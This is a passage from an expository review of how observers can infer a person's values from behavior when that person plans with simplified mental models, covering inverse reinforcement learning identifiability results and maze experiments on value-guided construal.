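The two accounts also differ about where people make mistakes. In both, small losses are more common than large ones. In the noisy-rational model, only the size of the loss matters, but in value-guided construal, it also matters how much a person has to keep in mind to avoid the loss. Take the person with a penalty of 0.5 per detail, and suppose that another shortcut also saves one step but involves three details, perhaps two gates and a staircase. The penalty for representing passage B is 0.5, which is less than the one step it saves, while the penalty for the gates and staircase is 1.5, which is more. This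 person will use the passage and miss the other shortcut. With a β of 3, the noisy-rational model gives a 4.7% chance of missing each one.

An observer can also look at what happens when the stakes rise. If a heavy bag doubles the penalty for each step, representing the wall alone has a value of −25.5 and representing both details has a value of −25. The person with a penalty of 1.5 per detail, who almost always took the detour, will now almost always use the passage. In the noisy-rational model, the chance of taking the longer route falls from 4.7% to about 0.25%. Mistakes become rarer in both models, so a fall alone doesn't show which is right, but a change from nearly always making the mistake to nearly never making it is much harder to explain as noise.

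Increasing the mental effort required should have the opposite effect. If a phone call raises the effort of including a detail from 0.5 to 1.5, the person stops using the passage. A noisy-rational observer could lower β during the call, but would then expect more mistakes of every kind rather than the same mistake each time.

The contrast is weaker for some kinds of inattention. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, studied people who can investigate their options before choosing but have to pay for information in the way that Sims proposed. They proved that the best strategy leads to choices of the form

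P(i) = exp((vᵢ + wᵢ) / λ) / Σⱼ exp((vⱼ + wⱼ) / λ)

where vᵢ is the true payoff of option i, λ is now the cost of information, and wᵢ is a bonus for options that looked promising beforehand. If the person had no reason to tell the options apart in advance, the bonuses are all equal and cancel out, leaving the ordinary softmax rule. Choices that fit the rule perfectly may thus come from people who have sensibly decided not to look any closer.

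If the bonuses differ, an observer who applies the ordinary rule will mistake them for differences in value. The walker may go to Y partly because Y looked promising from the street. As information becomes harder to get in this model, choices depend less on the true payoffs and more on what people believed beforehand. Unlike a walker who has overlooked the passage, people in this model know that every option exists and are unsure only how good each one is.

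All the predictions of value-guided construal depend on what counts as one detail. Ho and colleagues counted each obstacle in a maze as one, whatever its shape, which is reasonable when the researchers drew the obstacles themselves. On a real street, the passage might count as one detail or as three (an archway, a bend and a courtyard). At 0.5 per detail, the person in the example would represent the passage if it counted as one detail but leave it out if it counted as three.

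Researchers can also adjust the penalty for each detail, the temperature and any biases. Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising such assumptions when a model's predictions fail. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but a good fit after several revisions is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance. Ho and colleagues registered their main predictions before running the experiments, with α already fixed at 0.1. An observer watching a stranger on the street has no such safeguard, and may have to guess the reward, the details and their penalties from the same few walks.

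## The view that behavior alone cannot separate values from ignorance

Skeptics argue that watching a stranger take more walks would not be enough to identify the stranger's rewards and blind spots. In their view, even a complete record of what the stranger would do in every situation would not determine the stranger's values, unless the observer assumes something about how the stranger plans.

### Any reward can fit any behavior

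The central result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains everything the person knows, overlooks and gets wrong. For example, one planner might plan perfectly, while another plans on a value-guided construal. An observer sees only the policy and cannot tell from it which reward and planner produced it, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 is not enough to identify them.

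Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every reward function and every policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The walker who goes to Y could therefore have any taste in coffee.

The theorem holds even when the observer knows the true dynamics and the person's entire policy, so watching longer would add nothing. Its most important condition is that any rule counts as a planner. Its other conditions are that there are finitely many actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person takes one definite action in each state. The theorem doesn't apply if the observer settles on one planner in advance, such as perfect planning, which leaves only the ordinary ambiguities of IRL.

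An observer who doesn't settle on one explanation of the person's behavior can't safely help the person either. Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one. Whatever policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the behavior gives that policy at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

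When too many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three pairs that fit any behavior.

| How the person plans | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same things whatever the reward | Nothing |
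| Perfectly greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the actions observed |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly the actions observed |

All three pairs in the table are about as simple as an explanation of the behavior can be. If a pair fits the behavior, running its planner on its reward generates that behavior, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behavior. Given a program for the behavior, each of the three takes only a few more lines. This assumes that basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, are short to write in the chosen programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which they are not.

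Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior. One explanation might be that a walker likes X and has overlooked the passage. The opposite explanation reverses all the walker's rewards and has the planner reverse them back before it starts. This walker behaves the same way but dislikes everything the first one likes, and the program describing it is barely longer. A preference for simplicity therefore favors the first explanation only slightly, and watching the walker for longer doesn't strengthen that preference.

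Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the three in the table. They argue that a reasonable account would have to specify exactly how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a bias. But human behavior is complex too, so they would need to show that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the shortest program for the behavior. If people do produce their behavior by pursuing goals using partial models of the world, the shortest program might contain those goals and models, but its mirror image would be nearly as short.

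Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The assumptions can be simple. An observer can rule out the anti-rational planner by assuming that people mostly get what they want when a task is easy. If the observer also assumes that people mostly care about outcomes rather than performing particular movements, the greedy pair becomes implausible.

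Resource rationality could be another source of such assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann doubt it. They think the approach would be extremely hard to carry out, and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection hardly applies to the maze experiments on construal, because the researchers chose the goal and scored each plan by it. It matters more when an observer watches someone walk down a street and doesn't know their goal.

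### The same problem with simplified models

The theorem relies on planners as strange as one that ignores the reward. An observer can exclude these by assuming that people plan perfectly on whatever model of the world they have. But if that model can be anything, the observer still can't separate values from ignorance by behavior alone.

Suppose a hotel room has a heating switch with two halves. Pressing the left half makes the next hour warm, and pressing the right half makes it cool. A guest presses the left half every hour, whatever the temperature. The guest may like warmth and understand the switch, or may like cool air and mistakenly believe the left half cools the room and the right half warms it. An hour at the temperature the guest likes is worth 1, any other hour is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

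| | Likes warmth, understands the switch | Likes the cool, has the halves reversed |
|---|---|---|
| What the guest expects from the left half | A warm hour | A cool hour |
| Expected value of what follows a press on the left | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Expected value of what follows a press on the right | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

Each guest expects that pressing left will make them comfortable for good, which is worth 10 from the next hour on, and that pressing right would mean one uncomfortable hour first. Pressing left is better by 0.9 for both guests. Even if they sometimes slip, the softmax rule gives both the same chance of pressing left, so an observer could not tell them apart even after watching for a year.

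The construction works for almost any reward that depends on the state. It assumes the person believes that whatever they actually do leads to the state with the highest reward, and that anything else would lead to the state with the lowest. Every observed action is then the best one under that person's model.

There are exceptions. If the reward is the same in every state, all actions tie under any beliefs, so the reward can't explain why the guest always presses left. Beliefs about what an action leads to can't compensate for a large enough dislike of the action itself. If reaching for the left half reduces the guest's reward by more than 0.9 each time, no internal dynamics make pressing it every hour worthwhile. Someone who cares only about the immediate reward of an action, with a discount factor of 0, will behave the same whatever they believe about its consequences.

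An observer can take into account how common such beliefs are. Suppose a survey finds that one guest in 20 mixes up the two halves of the switch, and that guests are equally likely to prefer warm and cool rooms. After one press on the left, the probability that this guest likes warmth is 95%. If the guest never learns, it is still 95% after a hundred presses, because only the survey provides evidence about whether the guest has misunderstood the switch. In practice, a guest who prefers a cool room would probably notice the heat and try the other half, which is a reason to doubt models in which false beliefs persist despite constant evidence against them.

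The other response is to limit which models of the world a person can have. Value-guided construal does this, because a construal can leave out parts of the true dynamics but can't reverse them. Suppose a guest who likes the cool leaves out what one half of the switch does, and so expects pressing it to leave the temperature unchanged. Pressing left still never looks better to the guest than pressing right, so omission can't explain why this guest would press left every hour. In the café example, a walker who deliberately takes the passage to X must have the passage in mind, and presumably likes X better, but a walker who goes to Y could prefer either café.

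*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, limits the planner instead of the model. It assumes that people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again, which lets an observer infer their goals even from actions that end in failure. Practical methods for estimating internal dynamics rely on similar limits. With all these methods, the truth may lie outside the limits. For example, an observer who assumes that people's models only leave things out will confidently misjudge the one guest in 20 who has the switch backwards.

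### An older version of the problem in decision theory

Economists and philosophers met this problem decades earlier, when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. In the standard theory, a person values a bet by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of the payoff there, and adding up the results:

V(f) = Σₛ μ(s) · uₛ(f(s))

Here f(s) is what the bet f pays in state s, μ(s) is the person's probability for that state, and uₛ is their utility for money in that state. If we double the probability of a state relative to the others and halve the utility of everything that happens in it, no choice between bets changes. For example, a walker who is sure the passage leads to a café worth 5 behaves like one who thinks it is equally likely to lead to a café worth 10 or to nothing.

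Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates the difficulty with a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together. If it is worth three times as much to her then, the same indifference implies that she thinks he has a 75% chance.

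Leonard Savage, who developed the most influential version of the theory in 1954, avoided the problem by assuming that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. When Robert Aumann objected in a letter, Savage conceded that the problem was serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports an early view among theorists that the problem hardly matters, because every way of explaining the bets through a combination of belief and utility predicts the same bets. That is reasonable if the goal is only to predict bets, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use an expert's beliefs in their own decisions, or an observer who wants to know what the walker would like if there were a sign at the passage.

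Theorists have since proposed several solutions. Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs, since their effort shows how much they care which one does. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) derived probabilities and utilities together without requiring any connection between a person's preferences in different states. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) examines a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. For example, a researcher might ask the woman how she would bet if she knew that the chance of recovery was one half. She never faces that choice, so the researcher has to trust her answer.

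Tsakas's own solution uses only bets, but on something she has no stake in. Suppose her husband enters a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, so her bets about that reveal her beliefs. Say they show that she would put the chance that he took the drug at 80% if he recovered and 40% if he didn't. Since the overall chance that he took the drug is 50%, she must give him a 25% chance of recovering in the trial. She therefore gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, and so the same chance without any trial. Tsakas acknowledges that this replaces one assumption with another, but it lets a researcher choose an assumption that is easy to believe.

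An observer of the walker could look for something similar, such as a choice that depends on whether the walker knows about the passage but has nothing to do with coffee. For example, someone who takes the passage to get out of the rain knows it is there.

### Accurate predictions can come with the wrong values

In what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. The observer can already predict the person perfectly, so greater accuracy can't help. The observer still needs a model of the person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to tell which parts of the behavior reflect what the person wants and which are errors.

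Steinhardt and Evans add, in a post on IRL, that with less data the most accurate model may be the wrong one. They imagine somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model with the right goal but a few errors about how the person pursues it could easily do worse. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, only the first model would predict that the person will carry on with the boring task.

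Watching the person in new circumstances doesn't always expose the error, though. Steinhardt and Evans offer a harder version of the smoker example, in which Bob would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. The theory that Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behavior well in new circumstances too, and people who doubt it rely on what they know about addiction.

A model can include psychological knowledge of this kind. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's simulations, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. An observer who assumes that she plans well apart from random slips is very confident after six days that finishing the task is worth less to her than the effort. Another observer allows that she may give too much weight to the present, and never becomes confident that she doesn't care. This modest addition prevents the worst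 mistake, but Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relationship between preferences and behavior is much more complex than any of the standard models, so an observer who has fixed one error should expect others.

Christiano accepts that IRL can work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that it can work for tasks like designing a city or running a company. Steinhardt and Evans mention the alternative of giving more weight to choices that people make after long reflection or after trying out the options. This also relies on an assumption, that reflection brings choices closer to values, but many people would accept it.

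### What behavior reveals about a model of the world

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the reverse problem of how much an observer who already knows an AI system's goal can work out about its model of the world. They assume that the system chooses the best action according to its model, and that the model is right about the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

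In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI has learned exactly how patients do on each treatment. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two models of the world that both fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different treatments for the new patients. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the AI might believe the second treatment is worse than the first by as much as 0.4, or better by as much as 0.8.

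So the observer has learned something, but not enough to rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when behavior rules out an action after a known change to the environment. Ruling out an action is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old environment, and observing the system in several environments lets the observer rule out more. If the system knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

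When the observer also doesn't know the goal and can't assume anything about it, the range is as wide as possible. But a rough idea of the goal is enough to narrow it. In the example, if the AI is pursuing its own notion of health, and that notion counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the official measure, the range is −0.64 to 0.82.

These limits are optimistic for someone observing the walker, because the walker's model is wrong about the street being observed. Bellot and colleagues allow for small errors in the system's beliefs, which widen the range a little. Their results support a moderate skepticism, in which behavior is rarely enough to identify a person's beliefs or values but can rule out some combinations, and each plausible assumption rules out more.

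### What people value about things they have left out

The arguments so far assume that there is a fact about what the walker wants, even if the observer can't discover it. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) questions whether there always is one. People care about things they can only infer, such as other people's happiness. Their values therefore apply to objects in their own model of the world, and some of those objects may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and who wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. An assistant with a more accurate model of the world has nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost, so it can't tell whether it has given this person what they want.

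The same question arises about real things missing from the person's model. Value-guided construal assumes that the rewards a person plans with also apply in the real world. This assumption is justified in the maze experiments because every square appears in both the construal and the real task.

Someone who leaves the couch out of their plan for moving a table still knows about the couch, and would say at once that they don't want to hit it. Wentworth's account allows for this because it holds that people fill in parts of their model as they need them. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger they have never thought about.

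The assumption is weaker for a newcomer who has never heard of café X. Assigning X a value of 10 for this person is a prediction of how much they would like it. The prediction may be good if they have always liked quiet places with strong coffee. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that an AI has to make such predictions, because people care about much more than their actions can show, and that the structure of human values makes this possible. But there is little evidence to base a prediction on when people lack the concept altogether. Wentworth mentions genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into a premodern person's picture of the world at all. An observer who assigns that person a reward for it is making up a value for them.

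The problem can arise even with a familiar café. Suppose X treats its staff badly, and the walker would avoid it if that came to mind. The walker plans with a reward of 10 for X, but the reward would be much lower if everything were taken into account. An observer can't infer the lower reward from the walker's visits to X, because those visits depend only on what the walker has in mind. The observer could mention the staff. If the walker then stays away, they may have acted on a value they already held, or they may have formed it during the conversation.

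## Whether people leave out the details that matter least

An observer can rule out some combinations of values and ignorance if people leave out details in a known pattern. The main evidence for one proposed pattern, value-guided construal, comes from experiments in which Ho and colleagues had 825 adults plan routes through mazes and measured which obstacles they paid attention to.

### The mazes and the predictions

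Each maze was a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Participants used the arrow keys to move a blue circle to a goal. Every maze had black walls in the shape of a plus sign at its center and seven blue obstacles around them, each four squares in size. Participants could see the whole maze. The start, the goal and the obstacles changed on every trial, so nobody could reuse an old route. In the first experiment, participants earned ten cents per maze if they kept moving. They had about five seconds to look before the first move and one second for each move after that.

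In a post for general readers, Ho and colleagues simplify the model's prediction to a rule that an obstacle belongs in the construal if, and only if, removing it would change the best route. Suppose obstacle A blocks a good route through the lower right of the maze, so the best remaining route goes through the upper left. Removing A would change the best route, so A belongs in the construal. Obstacles B and C do not, because the best route would be the same without them. The experiments compared the model's probability for each obstacle with what people noticed and remembered.

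### What people noticed and remembered

In the first experiment, 161 participants went through twelve mazes. After each maze, they saw its seven obstacles highlighted one at a time and rated how aware they had been of each on an eight-point scale. When the model's probability for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, its awareness rating was almost one point higher on average.

Ho and colleagues also sorted the 84 obstacles twice, once by whether the model gave them a probability above one half and once by whether people's average awareness of them was in the upper half of the scale. The two sortings agreed far more often than they would by chance.

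These participants could see the obstacles while they moved, so they might have rated an obstacle highly because they had just steered around it, even if it had played no part in their planning. A second experiment, with 162 new participants, therefore hid the obstacles after the first step, although they still blocked the way. People also had much longer to plan before moving. On a random half of the trials, the maze ended after two steps and the rating questions followed immediately. The relationship was nearly as strong on these trials (about 0.7 points per standard deviation) as on completed trials (0.8), so most of the pattern was present before people had followed their route.

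Two problems remained. Awareness ratings rely on people's ability to report what they were thinking, and obstacles that matter to a route usually lie next to it, so people might just notice whatever is near their intended path.

Ho and colleagues designed four "critical" mazes to deal with the second problem. In these mazes, some obstacles affect which route is best but lie far from it. In the lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho illustrates the idea with a truck blocking a distant bridge. A driver who knows about the truck will cross the river somewhere else and never come near the truck, even though it is the reason for the detour.

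To deal with the first problem, they tested the memory of 78 participants. After each critical maze, participants saw the grid with only the center walls and two obstacles, one green and one yellow. They had to pick the one that had been in the maze and rate their confidence. When the probability was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high, which would raise accuracy from 70% to 82%, for example. Confidence was also about 0.7 points higher on an eight-point scale.

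Another 78 participants rated their awareness of the obstacles in the same mazes, and their ratings rose by 1.2 points. The ratings seem to be a reasonable substitute for a memory test, because people who took the memory test did best on the obstacles that others had rated highly. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between memory performance and awareness ratings.

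The last measure recorded attention while people were still planning. Participants could see the start and the goal, but each obstacle was visible only while the mouse pointer was over it. Once they started moving the circle, they couldn't uncover any more obstacles. In the twelve original mazes, with 167 participants, an obstacle whose probability was one standard deviation higher had twice the odds of being uncovered, and people who uncovered it looked at it for about 17% longer. In the critical mazes, with 179 participants, the same difference multiplied the odds by 2.2 and increased the looking time by about 45%.

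This result fits somewhat poorly with the basic theory, in which a person selects a construal and then uses it to plan. People can't judge whether a hidden obstacle matters before they find it, so the participants must have discovered at least some of the relevant obstacles by planning a route and checking what was in the way.

### Seeing a maze, or moving through it, without planning

Some obstacles may be easier to remember because of their shape or position, whether or not anybody plans a route around them. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the same mazes but gave them an unrelated task, pressing the space bar if a red dot appeared. Each new participant saw the maze for about as long as a matched participant who had planned, then answered the same memory questions. The version that tested recall had 88 participants.

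People could also remember an obstacle because they had moved past it. To test this, another 80 people each followed an earlier participant's exact path through the mazes by collecting "breadcrumbs" that appeared every two steps, so they didn't have to plan a route.

Ho and colleagues then predicted the planners' answers from the average answers of both control groups, and tested whether adding the model's probabilities improved the prediction. It did for accuracy, confidence and awareness, but the improvement was much larger for accuracy than for confidence. Allowing for the control groups reduced the estimated effect on accuracy only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58 in log odds, while the effect on confidence fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the link between relevance and confidence may therefore come from what a maze looks like and where people move in it, but most of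 the link with accuracy seems to come from planning.

### Ten other explanations

People who plan might remember some obstacles better even if they don't simplify the maze. They might keep the whole maze in mind, try out promising sequences of moves, and remember whatever got in the way. Attention would then be a by-product of planning, whereas in value-guided construal people choose what to attend to so that planning is easier. Ho and colleagues simulated two search methods of this kind, 200 times each per maze, and counted how often the search ran into each obstacle. Both methods tend to predict more attention to obstacles near the start, including those down promising dead ends.

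Two more rival measures came from the successor representation, which records the squares a person can expect to visit later from a given starting point. One was how much an obstacle overlapped the squares a person would pass through if the maze had no obstacles. The other was how close an obstacle was to a bottleneck, a narrow place connecting two larger areas.

The other six predictors used only an obstacle's position. Five were its distances from the person's path, the start, the goal, the center walls and the middle of the grid. The sixth was when in the trial the person came closest to it.

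Ho and colleagues put value-guided construal and its ten rivals into one statistical model, then removed them one at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted. For trials where people had not yet followed a route, the analysis used an obstacle's distance from the best path instead of its distance from the path taken. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rises as the fit gets worse and includes a small penalty for every predictor. If removing a predictor raises the score a lot, that predictor carries information that the others lack. The figures below come from their paper.

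| What people did | Mazes | Rise in AIC without value-guided construal | Largest rise from removing a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated awareness, obstacles visible throughout | Original | 499 | 1,080 (distance from path taken) |
| Rated awareness after planning and finishing the maze | Original | 280 | 508 (distance from path taken) |
| Rated awareness after planning and two steps | Original | 204 | 244 (distance from best path) |
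| Uncovered an obstacle | Original | 292 | 163 (distance from best path) |
| Time spent looking at it | Original | 175 | 113 (distance from bottleneck) |
| Recalled an obstacle's position | Critical | 112 | 6 (distance from path taken) |
| Rated confidence in recall | Critical | 179 | 9 (distance from middle of grid) |
| Rated awareness | Critical | 484 | 72 (distance from path taken) |
| Uncovered an obstacle | Critical | 181 | 94 (overlap with expected squares) |
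| Time spent looking at it | Critical | 249 | 38 (distance from middle of grid) |

Value-guided construal came first or second on every measure. In the original mazes, however, awareness ratings depended more on how close an obstacle was to the path. This was true even when people had taken only two steps, so moving past the obstacles can't fully explain it. People apparently noticed obstacles near their intended route whether or not they mattered.

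The critical mazes show that relevance has an effect apart from nearness. They don't show how important it usually is compared with nearness, because Ho and colleagues built them to separate the two. An observer guessing what somebody has in mind should probably consider both. In the café example, the walker goes right past the mouth of the passage, which is some reason to think they noticed it.

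The knock-out analysis also can't rule out explanations beyond the ten rival explanations it tested, all of which left some of the pattern unexplained.

### Construals that change along the way

In the basic theory, a person's construal either includes an obstacle for the whole trip or leaves it out entirely. People's responses were more graded. Some obstacles matter only for the first few moves, while others affect decisions across much of the maze.

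The version of the theory in which people revise their construal as they go can represent this. It scores each obstacle by the proportion of time the obstacle is in the construal. Ho and colleagues used this version in the knock-out analysis above, with its settings fixed in advance. They also fitted it to the data separately for each measure, trying 300 combinations of four noise settings and keeping the one that fit best.

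In the critical mazes, the fitted model accounted for 87% of the variation between obstacles in recall accuracy, 81% in confidence and 74% in awareness. In the original mazes, it accounted for 53% of the variation in awareness when the obstacles stayed visible and 44% when people had to plan in advance. It did less well when people uncovered obstacles with a mouse pointer, accounting for 42% of the variation in which obstacles they uncovered in the original mazes and 61% in the critical ones. For looking times, it accounted for 30% and 48%. The fit improved when Ho and colleagues allowed for habits such as staying near the edge of the maze.

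These percentages are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 300 attempts. They also describe averages over many participants. A model can accurately predict that most people will remember obstacle A but still predict poorly whether a particular person had A in mind, which is what an observer needs to know to infer that person's values.

### What the mazes leave open

Ho and colleagues conclude that people "optimally balance" the complexity of a construal against its usefulness. Their results more firmly support the weaker claim that people pay more attention to an obstacle when the best construal is more likely to contain it. A person could show this pattern and still regularly keep a few useless obstacles in mind or forget some useful ones.

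The experiments also did not vary the importance of a detail, or the effort of remembering it, while keeping the maze the same. They therefore don't test the predictions that a walker will start using a shortcut when carrying a heavy bag, or stop using it during a phone call. Ho and colleagues list the effects of time, constraints and mental costs as questions for future work. The reward-guided prior lets an observer infer from an omission that a person didn't care much about what they missed. It depends on people being more likely to consider a detail when more is at stake, and the evidence for that is so far indirect.

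A computer found the best construal by trying every subset of obstacles, so a good match shows roughly which construal people end up with, but not how they arrive at it.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues ran a laboratory version with 35 people and 24 new mazes. Participants had six seconds to plan while keeping their eyes on the center of the screen, and eye tracking confirmed that they mostly did. Participants were again more aware of the obstacles that were relevant according to the model.

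The theory has also been tested outside mazes. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, asked people to predict where a ball would land after falling through obstacles. At first, value-guided construal predicted people's memory for the obstacles well, with a correlation of 0.82. But in scenes designed to distinguish it from a rival theory, the correlation was −0.65. People remembered obstacles that the ball would hit, even those that mattered least according to value-guided construal because they made no difference to which of five buckets the ball landed in.

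### From omissions to mistakes

If people leave out what matters least, their omissions should seldom do much harm. Participants solved 95% of da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' laboratory mazes in under 20 seconds and with no more than nine extra moves. An observer of their routes would have had few large mistakes to explain.

Departing from the best construal didn't seem to hurt participants either. They were faster on trials where their awareness was further from the model's predictions. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that the maze's layout may have affected both awareness and speed. For example, mazes with most of the relevant obstacles on one side were easier to solve, which the theory doesn't account for. Whatever the reason, an unusual construal is not in itself a sign of a bad plan.

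The maze experiments also differ from the café example in what people could overlook. All the details in the mazes were obstacles, and somebody who forgets an obstacle on their route will run into it and can then correct the plan. Forgetting an opening, such as the passage in the café example, causes no collision, so the walker reaches café Y with no reason to think that anything went wrong.

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, studied omissions of this second kind. They started from functional fixedness, the tendency to overlook an unfamiliar use for a familiar object. In an experiment from the 1940s, Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on the wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Many people miss this because they think of the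 box only as a container, though they accept the answer as soon as they hear it.

In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho gives an example much like the walker's. A pedestrian can think of a building as one solid obstacle or as a network of rooms and hallways that might offer a way through. Treating it as solid is usually sensible, because people rarely walk through other people's homes to get to work. But a pedestrian who is used to this simplification may keep it even when there is a useful way through.

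The experiments reproduced this situation with mazes made of notched blocks. People could plan with the blocks alone, which was simpler, or with both the blocks and the notches. In the early mazes the notches were not much use, and people tended to ignore them. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people often still ignored them and took a longer route.

Two studies, with 377 and 294 adults, compared people's behavior with a model in which it takes effort both to represent details and to switch between ways of representing a maze. The model explained when people took the best route, when they took a worse one and how long they took to respond. The 377 participants completed twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. In the lecture, Ho reports that the kind of training strongly affected what they did, but that this effect weakened somewhat over the trials.

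These results come closest to showing how people's simplified models could mislead someone inferring their values. People who wanted to reach the goal repeatedly took a longer route because their simplified model left out a shortcut. An observer who didn't know their goal might have concluded that they disliked notches.

In the notched mazes, what people left out also depended on what had been useful before, whereas in the basic theory a shortcut should enter the construal as soon as it is available, provided it saves enough steps. An observer who sees the walker pass a valuable shortcut therefore can't conclude that the walker doesn't want to go where it leads, even if the passage is in plain view. The walker may have learned to ignore passages in a town where they were no use.

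## How people arrive at a simplified model, and what else limits their planning

A person could find the best construal by comparing plans made with and without each detail, but this requires having every detail in mind already, as the example in passage B showed. Chen and colleagues point out that choosing a construal this way takes more computation than not simplifying at all, so it can't be how people save effort.

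The number of construals to evaluate also grows quickly, from 128 for a maze with seven obstacles to more than a million for a street with twenty details. In the lecture, Ho suggests starting with an empty construal and adding details bit by bit, and argues that this kind of search could efficiently come close to the best construal. Even then, the person would have to score each candidate against the real task. People could instead rely on what was useful in the past, but Chen and colleagues doubt that this carries over easily to unfamiliar tasks.

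An observer needs to know how people arrive at their construals, because the reward-guided prior treats the omission of a detail as a sign that it wasn't worth much to the person. If people form construals in some way that has little to do with worth, omissions are weaker evidence about their values.

### Adding details one at a time

In Chen and colleagues' just-in-time model, people start with almost nothing in mind and add an obstacle only when an imagined route runs into it. In a maze, the model works like this:

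1. **Simulate.** The person plans a route around the obstacles they have in mind, which at first are only the walls in the center, and imagines moving one square along it.
2. **Look ahead.** The person checks the next square of the route against the real maze, which is still in view.
3. **Encode.** If an obstacle covers that square, the person adds it to the construal and plans a new route from the imagined position.
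4. **Forget.** Obstacles that the person hasn't needed for a while may drop out of mind.

The cycle repeats until the imagined route reaches the goal. The person looks up details in the maze as the route reaches them, rather than holding them all in mind. They never compare construals or plan on the full maze.

The planner in step 1 is a noisy version of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. It chooses which squares to explore based on their distance from the start and estimated distance from the goal, with some randomness, so the same person may begin with different routes on different days.

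In the just-in-time model, the route a person imagines first matters a great deal. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes, one on the left and one on the right, and an obstacle blocks the far end of the left one. In value-guided construal, people nearly always have this obstacle in mind, because without it their plan might go left and get stuck. In the just-in-time model, people discover the obstacle only if they imagine going left first. Those who imagine going right first reach the goal in their imagination without thinking about the left side.

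### How well the just-in-time model fits

Chen and colleagues compared the models on data from the original maze experiments and from their own experiments with a falling ball. The table shows how closely each model's predictions for individual obstacles correlated with what people did.

| What people did | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled an obstacle, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
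| Uncovered an obstacle with the mouse, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovered an obstacle with the mouse, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recalled an obstacle, falling ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recalled an obstacle, falling ball, scenes designed to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The maze memory data barely distinguish the models, whose predictions correlate at 0.95 with each other. The just-in-time model is much better at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered, a measure the basic theory fitted poorly.

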